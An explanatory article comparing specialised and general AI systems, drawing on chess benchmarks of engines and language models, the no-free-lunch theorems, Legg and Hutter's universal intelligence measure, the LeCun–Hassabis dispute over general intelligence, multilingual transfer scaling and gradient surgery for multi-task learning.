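# Specialised and general AI systems: performance on single tasks and robustness across contexts

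## What is being compared

Specialised AI systems do one task, or a small family of related tasks. General AI systems handle many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. People usually expect the specialised system to perform better on its own task, because all its data and design go into that one problem, and the general system to perform better when the problem changes. How far that is true depends on the task, on the two systems and, more than one might think, on what the comparison measures.

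Chess is the standard example. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of the Norwegian champion Magnus Carlsen, according to Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. (A rating is computed from results against other rated players; a side with a 400-point lead should take about ten points out of eleven.) A large language model learns from a vast body of text to continue a text, and it can also propose a move when someone types in a position. The strongest now play respectable chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster stands at 2730. Stockfish's rating is on a different scale, but nobody disputes that it is stronger. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*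 said in 2025 that Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", because nobody builds language models for one particular game.

A chess network such as Leela, the open-source program that Bhaskar and colleagues worked with, cannot explain its last move, because its two outputs are a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A language model will write a paragraph of reasons for its move, good or bad, and after that a recipe or a letter to the landlord. The chess network has no way of taking in a request for a recipe, so it would be wrong to call it bad at recipes.

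### The terms

A *task* is a kind of problem with a defined input, output and measure of success. In chess, the input is a position, the output is a legal move, and the measure of success is the result of the game. An *environment* is a setting with its own rules in which a system acts and receives observations and results, such as a chess server, a poker table or the streets of a town.

A *specialist* is a system built or tuned to do well on one task or a small family of tasks, and a *generalist* is a single system meant to handle many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. The distinction is a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built for the board game Go, went on to break records in chess and to play Atari video games. *Is “general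 intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, compares the two to show that one system can be more general than another even when both are far from able to do an everyday errand such as buying milk.

Which system does better overall depends on the *task distribution*, which is the range of tasks a system meets in training or testing and how often each occurs. Suppose a specialist scores 100 per cent at chess and zero on everything else, while a generalist scores 60 per cent on every task. If chess makes up 70 per cent of the requests, the specialist does better, with an average of 70 per cent, but if chess makes up only half, its average falls to 50 per cent and the generalist does better.

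A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position, is a distribution shift for any player who relies on memorised openings.

*Capacity* is how much a model of a given size can represent. Engineers usually measure size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The version of Leela that Bhaskar and colleagues used has 240 million parameters, while the general language model Kimi K3 has 2.5 trillion. As an article republished by O'Reilly in 2026 points out, most of a general model's parameters serve abilities that are useless for playing chess.

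*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on data from a narrower task. One method that needs relatively little compute, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which a developer can attach or remove.

The last item is the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and steps. The same model would get a different score with a different harness. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs a harness for language models that play games, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules for chess. At each turn the harness sends the model the position and all earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves. If the model replies with an illegal move, the harness tells it only that the move is invalid. After four failed attempts the model loses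 the game.

### Four questions that people run together

If Anyone Builds It describes two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her routes, and Beth spends more time planning each trip. But Beth can drive anywhere, find a way round rush-hour traffic, and could help lay out the streets of another town. Which of them is the better driver depends on the task.

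Specialised and general systems can be compared by their scores on a single task. At chess, the specialised engine scores highest, and if chess is all anyone wants, that comparison is enough. Chollet (2019) is very critical of single-task scores in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, but accepts them as the right measure when the task as first specified is the whole goal.

Systems can be compared by how cheaply they do a task, and the cheapest may not be the top scorer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plot each model's strength against its cost per turn or per game, and look for the models that no rival beats at an equal or lower price. In the party game Werewolf, one of these was Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which ranked sixth of eight on skill. Besides the cost of running it, a specialist needs someone to collect data and train it, whereas a general model works on the first day. O'Reilly's article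 presents this as the strongest argument for general models, especially for a young company that has yet to work out what its problem is.

*Robustness* is how much of its performance a system keeps when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a small reason not to assume that general systems are more robust. It tested Stockfish and six language models on a chess position that was illegal because it had a white pawn on the first rank. Stockfish evaluated the position at about five pawns in White's favour. Four of the language models also returned a number, one of them indicating a certain win, and the call to a fifth failed. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the position was illegal. This is one position and a set of 2025 models, so it settles little, but it shows that broad training does not by itself make a system detect bad input.

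The remaining comparison is of *adaptation*, which is how quickly, or from how little data, a system learns a task it was not prepared for. The comparison has to specify what does the learning, because a general training method can produce specialised systems. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is a training method that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each network it trained played only one of them.

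### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call a system narrow when it has trained on little variety, when its owners use it for one purpose, or when it is small. Leela is narrow in all three ways, and so is a toy that the author of the O'Reilly article trained at home, a language model of 15 million parameters for chess alone. (It predicted a human player's next move 27 per cent of the time, so narrowness is no guarantee of skill.)

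A fine-tuned language model can be specialised in one sense and general in another. *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models at chess, includes Qwen3-8B-Chess. The researchers made it by taking Qwen3-8B, a general model trained on a wide range of text, and training it further on chess. It is narrow in use but broad in training, because the chess training was added to the general training. Its 8 billion parameters are far fewer than Kimi K3's but about 33 times as many as Leela's.

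Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately combined a specialised system with a general one. Their system, QUEEN, plays chess and explains its moves. The explanations required a model that could already use English, so they joined the chess engine Leela to SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with little or no chess training. The general training also caused a slight problem, because words like "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess. To avoid those associations, the researchers gave the model new symbols for the twelve kinds of piece.

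A general model can also be small, or be used for only one task. Gemma 4 26B is a generalist that is small enough for a single consumer graphics card. A firm that uses the largest model on the market only to sort invoices has a system that is narrow only in its use.

Arguments about narrow AI tend to start from one meaning of "narrow" and end with a conclusion about another. The claim that narrow systems break when conditions change is about how varied their training was, while the claim that they are cheap is mostly about their size. Neither claim has to be true of a fine-tuned language model just because it does only one job.

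### Three meanings of "general"

"General" is no more precise. Its plainest meaning is breadth of skill. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a system's expected score on a task drawn from the task distribution. It adds that two systems may have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones, so a comparison also needs to show how success falls as difficulty rises. Skill can also be uneven across different kinds of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess table but lost money at poker.

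Dhar and colleagues argue that tests should measure breadth instead of "intelligence", using the example of three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The example shows the danger of a fixed list of tasks, but it doesn't show that the successful robot could learn an unfamiliar sport, since polo was among its tasks from the start.

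Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to learn skills for tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. In his view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the action recorded for it. With enough examples, the table could master any video game without getting any better at handling novelty. A person has to learn chess with abilities that are useful for many other tasks, but a machine may come to play well by a shortcut.

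The broadest meaning of "general" comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of 2007, which scores a system on its success across all computable environments (those whose behaviour a computer program could generate), giving more weight to simpler ones. Chollet rejects any such absolute scale, holding that generality always has a scope, which someone has to choose. He thinks that even humans, the usual model of general intelligence, are highly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

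### What a fair comparison holds equal

Bhaskar and colleagues rate QUEEN, a small specialist chess system, at 2697, far above the generalists GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro. By their account, it has about a thousandth as many parameters. The specialist beat the generalists at chess in these tests, but the two sides differed in much more than specialisation.

QUEEN and the general models differed in their training data. QUEEN went through seven rounds of training, each using roughly 400,000 chess positions, with Stockfish checking the moves. The general models learned from whatever chess their training data contained. Measuring the effect of specialisation itself would require training both on the same positions.

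The systems also differed in tools, since QUEEN has a chess engine's network inside it and its rivals had none. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that, in the researchers' results, the engine network alone rates 2987 and QUEEN's language side without it rates 514. Building in an engine is sensible for a system whose purpose is to explain strong moves, but it means the results are not a like-for-like comparison between kinds of language model.

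The harness is one of the tools, and it can change a score considerably. Qwen3-8B-Chess made a legal move 99.6 per cent of the time when *ChessArena*'s harness listed the legal moves, and 69.3 per cent when it did not. OpenAI's o3 scored only 47.3 per cent in one mode of play, but nearly all the failures were replies in a format that the software could not read, so the score is a poor measure of its chess ability.

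Computing budget is harder to equalise. It includes the computation used for training and the computation used for each answer, and limiting the second alone can make a strong player weak. QUEEN's test opponents included four versions of Stockfish that differed only in how many positions they could examine per move; one was limited to 10 and another to 3,000. Outsiders can rarely set either budget for commercial language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the models through their makers' public interfaces, at default settings, and published the cost per turn so that readers could at least see the difference.

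The dates of the models being compared matter more than they used to. The conference version of *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of its 13 language models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* then reported a large gain in chess from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and by October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues had two general models rated above 2000. A new paper may still cover older general models, as when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in September 2026 on models chosen in February.

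Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model's rating at zero, so their leader's 1325 points cannot be compared with QUEEN's 2697. They also report margins of error, and the leader's range is about 200 points wide even though each pair of models played 40 games. QUEEN's rating is based on 32 games in all, and Novaknown notes that it has no margin of error.

Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, mainly because researchers compare the system they built with commercial models that they cannot retrain and whose parameters they cannot count. Someone choosing a chess tutor doesn't need the conditions met and can judge QUEEN as a whole, including its engine and its price. The conditions do need to be met to support the claim that QUEEN won because it was specialised.

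## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

One argument for specialised systems rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results from the 1990s, rather than on test results. The theorems are sound, but they depend on an assumption about how much weight each problem gets, and most of the debate since then has been about that assumption. People usually summarise the theorems as showing that no single method is best for every problem. This summary leaves out the assumption and makes a general system look like a poor choice, or even impossible.

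### The theorem and its smallest case

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies algorithms that search a finite set of points, each with a value, for a good value by evaluating one point after another. For example, the points might be delivery routes and the values their lengths. In this setting, a problem is any way of assigning values to points, and an algorithm is any rule for choosing the next point based on what the search has found so far.

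They proved that any two algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems. For any algorithms A and B,

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Here m is the number of evaluations, d is one particular sequence of m values, and P is the probability that the algorithm, run on f, turns up that sequence. Because the sums are equal for every sequence, the averages are also equal for any score that someone computes from the values, such as the best value found so far.

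The smallest interesting case has three points, a, b and c, each with a value of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. The table shows how many evaluations each of two search orders takes to find a 1 in seven of them. It omits the problem in which every value is 0, because there is no 1 to find.

| Values at a, b, c | Order a-b-c | Order c-b-a |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
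| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 11/7 | 11/7 |

All six orders take 11 evaluations in total, or about 1.57 per problem. Waiting to see the first value before choosing the second point doesn't help, because a 0 at one point doesn't indicate which of the other two is the better choice. On larger problems, climbing and descending do equally well at finding the highest point over all possible problems, although one would expect climbing to do better. Neither beats picking points at random.

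The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so their measure does not penalise a program for revisiting points or for taking a long time to choose each one. Algorithms with equal average performance can also differ greatly on single problems. One may beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many.

Now suppose the searcher knows that there is only one 1 and that it is equally likely to be at a or b. The order a-b-c finds it in one or two evaluations, or 1.5 on average. The order c-b-a takes 2.5 on average, because its first evaluation is at c, where the 1 cannot be.

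A set of problems can have structure without favouring any algorithm. Suppose there is exactly one 1, equally likely to be at any of the three points. This rules out four of the seven problems, but every order still performs equally well, taking 2 evaluations on average. Wolpert and Macready grant that no practitioner faces all problems with equal probability. But they argue that, in general, structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if the designer knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm. Their example is the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities), for which years of research have produced algorithms that fit the cases researchers care about.

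The theorem applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a method designed for one task does no better than a method designed for a thousand. The three-point example also shows why a generalist sometimes does worse than a specialist. Suppose the only 1 is at a in one task and at b in another. A specialist for either task finds the 1 in a single evaluation, while a generalist that uses the order a-b-c for both needs 1.5 on average. It needs the extra half evaluation because it has no information about which task has come up. With that information, it can go straight to the right point and match both specialists. It will still do badly when the 1 is at c, but this doesn't matter if that problem never comes up.

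### Why one method can do well on most problems that occur

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Any learner classifies unseen examples correctly 50 per cent of the time, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes. People have often cited this as a reason to build a special learner for each problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems share a great deal of structure, which a single learner can use.

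Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Nearly all strings are like the coin-toss record. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. Counting all problems equally therefore gives nearly all the weight to data with no pattern. On this basis, Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, that if the labels in a large enough dataset are random, no model of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

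Real datasets are very different from randomly labelled ones. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and a range of tables. For most of these datasets, the compressed version, including the network itself, was much smaller than the plain list of labels, which would not happen if the labels were random.

The other half of the reply concerns the learners. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even in data very different from the kind they were designed for. In one experiment they took tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were wrong.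 It still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what it had learned accounted for most of its accuracy.

Researchers have tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned more probability to the simple sequences than smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced repetitive strings far more often than chance would.

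These models are now outdated, but the result for untrained networks concerns their design, which is still in use. The paper described a move towards using one architecture, the transformer, for text, images and tables, instead of a different kind of model for each. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) criticises this trend but confirms that it has continued, reporting that models which predict text piece by piece now dominate work on "general" AI.

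The experiments show that one learner can do well on many unrelated problems, but not that it does best on each. For example, nobody would choose a network designed for photographs to predict airline delays. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many simple procedures that would generalise well and tends to learn shortcuts instead.

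They go too far in holding that the theorems should have no part in discussions of how to build models.

The theorems show why a bias towards simplicity matters, because without some bias of this kind a learner has no reason to expect anything in particular of the next example. Wolpert and Macready add that algorithms tie again if their performance is averaged over all the kinds of structure that problems might have. Preferring simplicity is therefore an assumption about the world, and the evidence for it is that it has worked so far. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that this kind of evidence is circular. Nobody has solved that problem, but it affects specialised and general learners equally.

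### A score over every environment

If equal weights make general ability impossible, other weights may make it possible. The best-known proposal is Legg and Hutter's, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula for the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols stand for the following:

- π is the system under assessment, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
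- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, and the reward defines the goal.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the system's universal intelligence.

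The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length. The weights have to decline in some way because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this measure. Its V is high for chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This learner would lose every game of chess, but it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

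Nobody can compute the score exactly, because being certain of K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell which of those programs will run for ever without producing a result. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the score by generating random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, using each as an environment, and discarding any that ran too long. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to compute K(μ).

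The approximation still depends on the choice of language. K varies with the *reference machine*, the computer the programs are written for. Legg and Veness point out that a machine built for handling lists would make the programs for list problems short, and so give those problems more weight. Changing the machine can change which of two systems scores higher. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) raises this as a main objection to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ. He proposes choosing the least specific rule that fits the examples instead of the shortest program. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

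The weights also fall very steeply as programs get longer. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits longer than the program for a coin-guessing game, chess would count for less by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. A system could therefore have an excellent score and be useless for any job that people would pay for. The formula does show that "better in general" can have a definite meaning. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that no method is better than any other on average if all outcomes are equally likely, but that some systems are better overall if simpler problems are more likely.

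### Generality up to a level of difficulty

A total score, however weighted, hides which tasks a system fails, which is the weakness Dhar and colleagues found in averages. Hernández-Orallo shows that the variance of a system's results is a poor measure of how evenly it performs. A system that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although its scores are the other's doubled. A system that fails every task has zero variance, so it counts as perfectly even.

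*I.G*, an earlier report by Hernández-Orallo (2018) from the Technical University of Valencia, measures evenness against difficulty. It gives each task a difficulty h and plots the share of tasks that the system solves at each level. The area under the curve is the system's *capability*, C. Its *spread* is the square root of 2m − C², where m is the sum over all levels of the difficulty multiplied by the share solved. *Generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

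For example, one hypothetical system solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 20. Both have a capability of 10. The first has an m of 50, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The second has an m of 100, so its spread is 10 and its generality is 0.1.

On this definition, a system with limited resources can be completely general, as long as it fails only on the hardest problems. This answers the concern at the start of the Valencia report that any finite system must favour some problems and so cannot be general. The answer depends on having a scale of difficulty, and different scales give different results. Hernández-Orallo also describes a case where generality is a mistake. If a few groups of hard problems come up more often than the many easy ones, it makes sense to prepare for those groups and neglect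 the rest.

### The dispute of December 2025

These questions became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans themselves. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

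Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system needs some specialisation around the problems it is learning. But he considered a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he argued that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

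LeCun answered at length in the 2026 paper on specialisation, which he wrote with Goldfeder and two others. They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act well in all computable environments, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense as the ability to adapt to any computable task, and argue that humans have neither. In their view, even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny part of all possible problems, and people do not notice the rest. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They recommend judging AI by how fast it adapts to useful tasks, which bears on the choice between one system and many.

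Both sides already accept that no finite system does well on all problems when all of them count equally. The theorem supports that claim but gives LeCun's side little else. Almost all the problems that humans cannot handle have no pattern. For example, nearly every rule that gives a yes or a no for each setting of 40 switches takes about a trillion bits to write down, and no learner, human or artificial, could predict its next answer from the previous ones. If failing at these problems makes humans specialised, then every possible machine is specialised too, including the adaptable one that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build.

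The theorem also does not count against Legg and Hutter's definition, although the paper uses it against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally, and with their weights some systems do better overall than others. The paper has a stronger objection, which is that nobody can measure the result.

LeCun's better evidence is about people. Losing to a computer at chess could mean only that humans reach their limit sooner, which Hernández-Orallo's definition treats as a matter of capability. To show that people are specialised, one has to find easy tasks at which they fail while they succeed at harder ones. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that superhuman chess is such an easy task, because it is not hard for a computer, while walking, which people find easy, is. Chollet's example of the longest route, where people do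 worse than a crude rule, also supports this. These examples are good evidence of specialisation only if difficulty means difficulty for a computer, not for people. Legg and Hutter had already called the human brain "quite specialised" in 2007, because so much of it deals with the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as high on their measure.

The theorem doesn't contradict Hassabis's claim, partly because the claim is so modest. With unlimited time, every search order in the three-point case finds the 1. A laptop can run any program, given enough memory, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. People want a general system to learn many things from a reasonable amount of data in a reasonable time, and the ability to compute anything in principle doesn't guarantee that. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is more relevant, since it concerns what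 brains have done with the time and memory they had.

The argument about finite energy is separate, and the theorem does not support it, because Wolpert and Macready do not count the computation an algorithm uses. The argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, which is roughly true of a system that stores a separate solution for each problem. According to a calculation in Hernández-Orallo's Valencia report, storing a solution to every problem whose shortest solution is up to 20 bits long would take about 40 million bits, and going up to 30 bits would take about 62 billion. A system that works out solutions as it needs them can be far smaller, though it needs more data and computing time. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Whether the tasks in one model share resources or compete for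 them depends on the limits of the model's capacity and data, which the theorem does not include.

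## What a task gains and loses when a model learns others too

Learning a second task can make a model better or worse at the first. Researchers call this *transfer*, or *negative transfer* when it is harmful. For example, a language model that trains on Spanish as well as Portuguese needs less Portuguese text to become good at Portuguese, while adding Urdu tends to make its Portuguese worse. Whether a general system can match a specialist at the specialist's own task depends on how much its other tasks help and how much they harm. Tasks can help each other through shared data and features, but they can also compete for the model's limited capacity and push the same parameters in opposite directions during training.

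### Sharing data

A simple statistical example shows when sharing data between tasks helps. Suppose each of two tasks is to estimate the average delivery time in a different town. The true averages differ by d, and each town supplies n measurements, each with a random error of variance s².

A specialist uses only its own town's measurements, and its expected squared error is s²/n. A pooled estimate averages all 2n measurements and gives both towns the same answer. Doubling the data halves the random part of the error, to s²/(2n). But the pooled average settles at the midpoint between the towns, which is d/2 away from each true value, and this adds d²/4. Pooling therefore wins when

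s²/(2n) + d²/4 < s²/n, that is, when d² < 2s²/n.

The table shows the result for s = 1. The middle columns give the errors for two towns that are 0.3 apart.

| Measurements per town (n) | Separate error at d = 0.3 | Pooled error at d = 0.3 | Pooling wins when d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.045 |

With ten measurements per town, the pooled estimate is about a quarter better than separate estimates. With a thousand, it is 23 times worse, because the extra data removes almost all the random error but not the error from treating two towns as one. Learning from related tasks therefore helps when data for a task is scarce, but a specialised model does better when there is plenty.

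A general system can pool the data partially, giving the other town's average a weight w and its own town's average a weight 1 − w. The best weight is w = (s²/n) / (2s²/n + d²), which gives an error of (1 − w)s²/n, always below the specialist's. At d = 0.3 and n = 10, the best weight is 0.34 and the error falls from 0.100 to 0.066. At n = 1,000, the best weight is 0.011 and the error falls by only one per cent. So even with the best weight, a general system gains almost nothing once data are plentiful. Calculating that weight also requires d, which in practice someone must estimate from the same data.

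A neural network trained on several tasks builds intermediate features, such as detectors for word endings, that more than one task can use. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of a target language. They trained a second model on an even mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on as much of the target language as the first, and the transfer score is zero. If it needs fewer, the score is positive.

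The researchers ran this test on 80 pairs of languages and estimated the scores of the other pairs from related measurements. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a second language typically did some harm, but less if it used the same script. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A.

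### Dividing capacity

The pooled estimate did badly with plentiful data because it used one number to represent two different averages. Two numbers could have represented both. A large network has far more parameters, but it also has far more information to represent, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality in language models the "curse of multilinguality".

Longpre and colleagues measured the curse with the most extensive set of experiments so far, 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the loss on each language:

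L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens per language, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The two that matter for transfer are φ (0.11) and ψ (−0.04). Because φ is positive, adding languages makes a model of fixed size worse at each of them, since they divide its capacity. The negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are more languages to learn from.

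To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total training text, which is 32 per cent less text per language. Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.84.

Training four specialist models, one per language, would take four times the computation of training one. By this formula, replacing them with one general model saves only about 4 per cent of that computation. The saving in size is much larger, because the general model has 1.4 times the parameters of one specialist, while the four specialists together have four times as many. However, each answer from the general model takes 1.4 times the computation of an answer from a specialist.

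These figures assume equal amounts of text in every language, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how useful it is. The penalty shrank as models grew, and the largest model in the study was far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.5 trillion parameters. The penalty is probably smaller for current commercial models, but nobody outside the companies that build them can repeat the experiment at that size.

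In the same study, Longpre and colleagues compared two ways to make a model for a single language: training one from scratch and continuing to train a multilingual model on that language. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) notes that continued training can overwrite the other languages, but this doesn't matter to someone who needs only one. Longpre and colleagues tested eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual start was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They have no explanation for the differences between languages, and the overtaking point would change if the multilingual model had a different mixture or a longer training run. But the pattern is what we would expect from the example of the two towns, since knowledge borrowed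 from other languages is valuable until there is enough text in the language itself.

### Opposing gradients

A model with enough capacity for two tasks may still learn them badly together because of how training adjusts its parameters. For each task, the training software computes a *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When a model learns two tasks together, the software bases this step on the sum of their gradients.

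Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined a test for whether two tasks pull in opposing directions. It uses the cosine of the angle between their gradients g₁ and g₂:

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The cosine between two tasks' gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The gradients conflict if the cosine is below zero.

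Two tasks can have conflicting gradients without either task getting worse. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B. The cosine between the gradients is about −0.32, so they conflict, because they have opposite signs for the first parameter. But a small gradient descent step using their sum, (1, 2), lowers both losses, because they have the same sign for the second. Conflict can do harm when one gradient is much larger than the other. If A's gradient is ten times as long, (20, 10), it dominates the sum, and the step increases B's loss.

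Yu and colleagues' remedy, gradient surgery, applies only when the cosine is negative. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

and the same for g₂, using the original g₁. In the example, A's long gradient becomes (15, 15) and B's becomes (−0.6, 1.2). The table gives the changes in loss for a step of 0.001 times the summed gradient.

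| Gradients | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (−1, 1) | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| (20, 10) and (−1, 1) | −0.490 | +0.008 |
| (20, 10) and (−1, 1), after surgery | −0.450 | −0.002 |

Gradient surgery slows task A's progress but lets task B improve too. The figures assume that the slope stays constant throughout the step. Where the loss curves sharply upwards, A improves less than its gradient implies and B worsens more. Yu and colleagues argued that real damage occurs only when the gradients conflict and differ in size and the curvature is also high.

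*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a method that removes the part of a task's gradient that conflicts with another task's, and reported improvements of more than 30 percentage points on some sets of tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) pointed out that, with many tasks, the method works well only if it goes through them in random order. This suggests that the conflicting part of a gradient should not always be removed.

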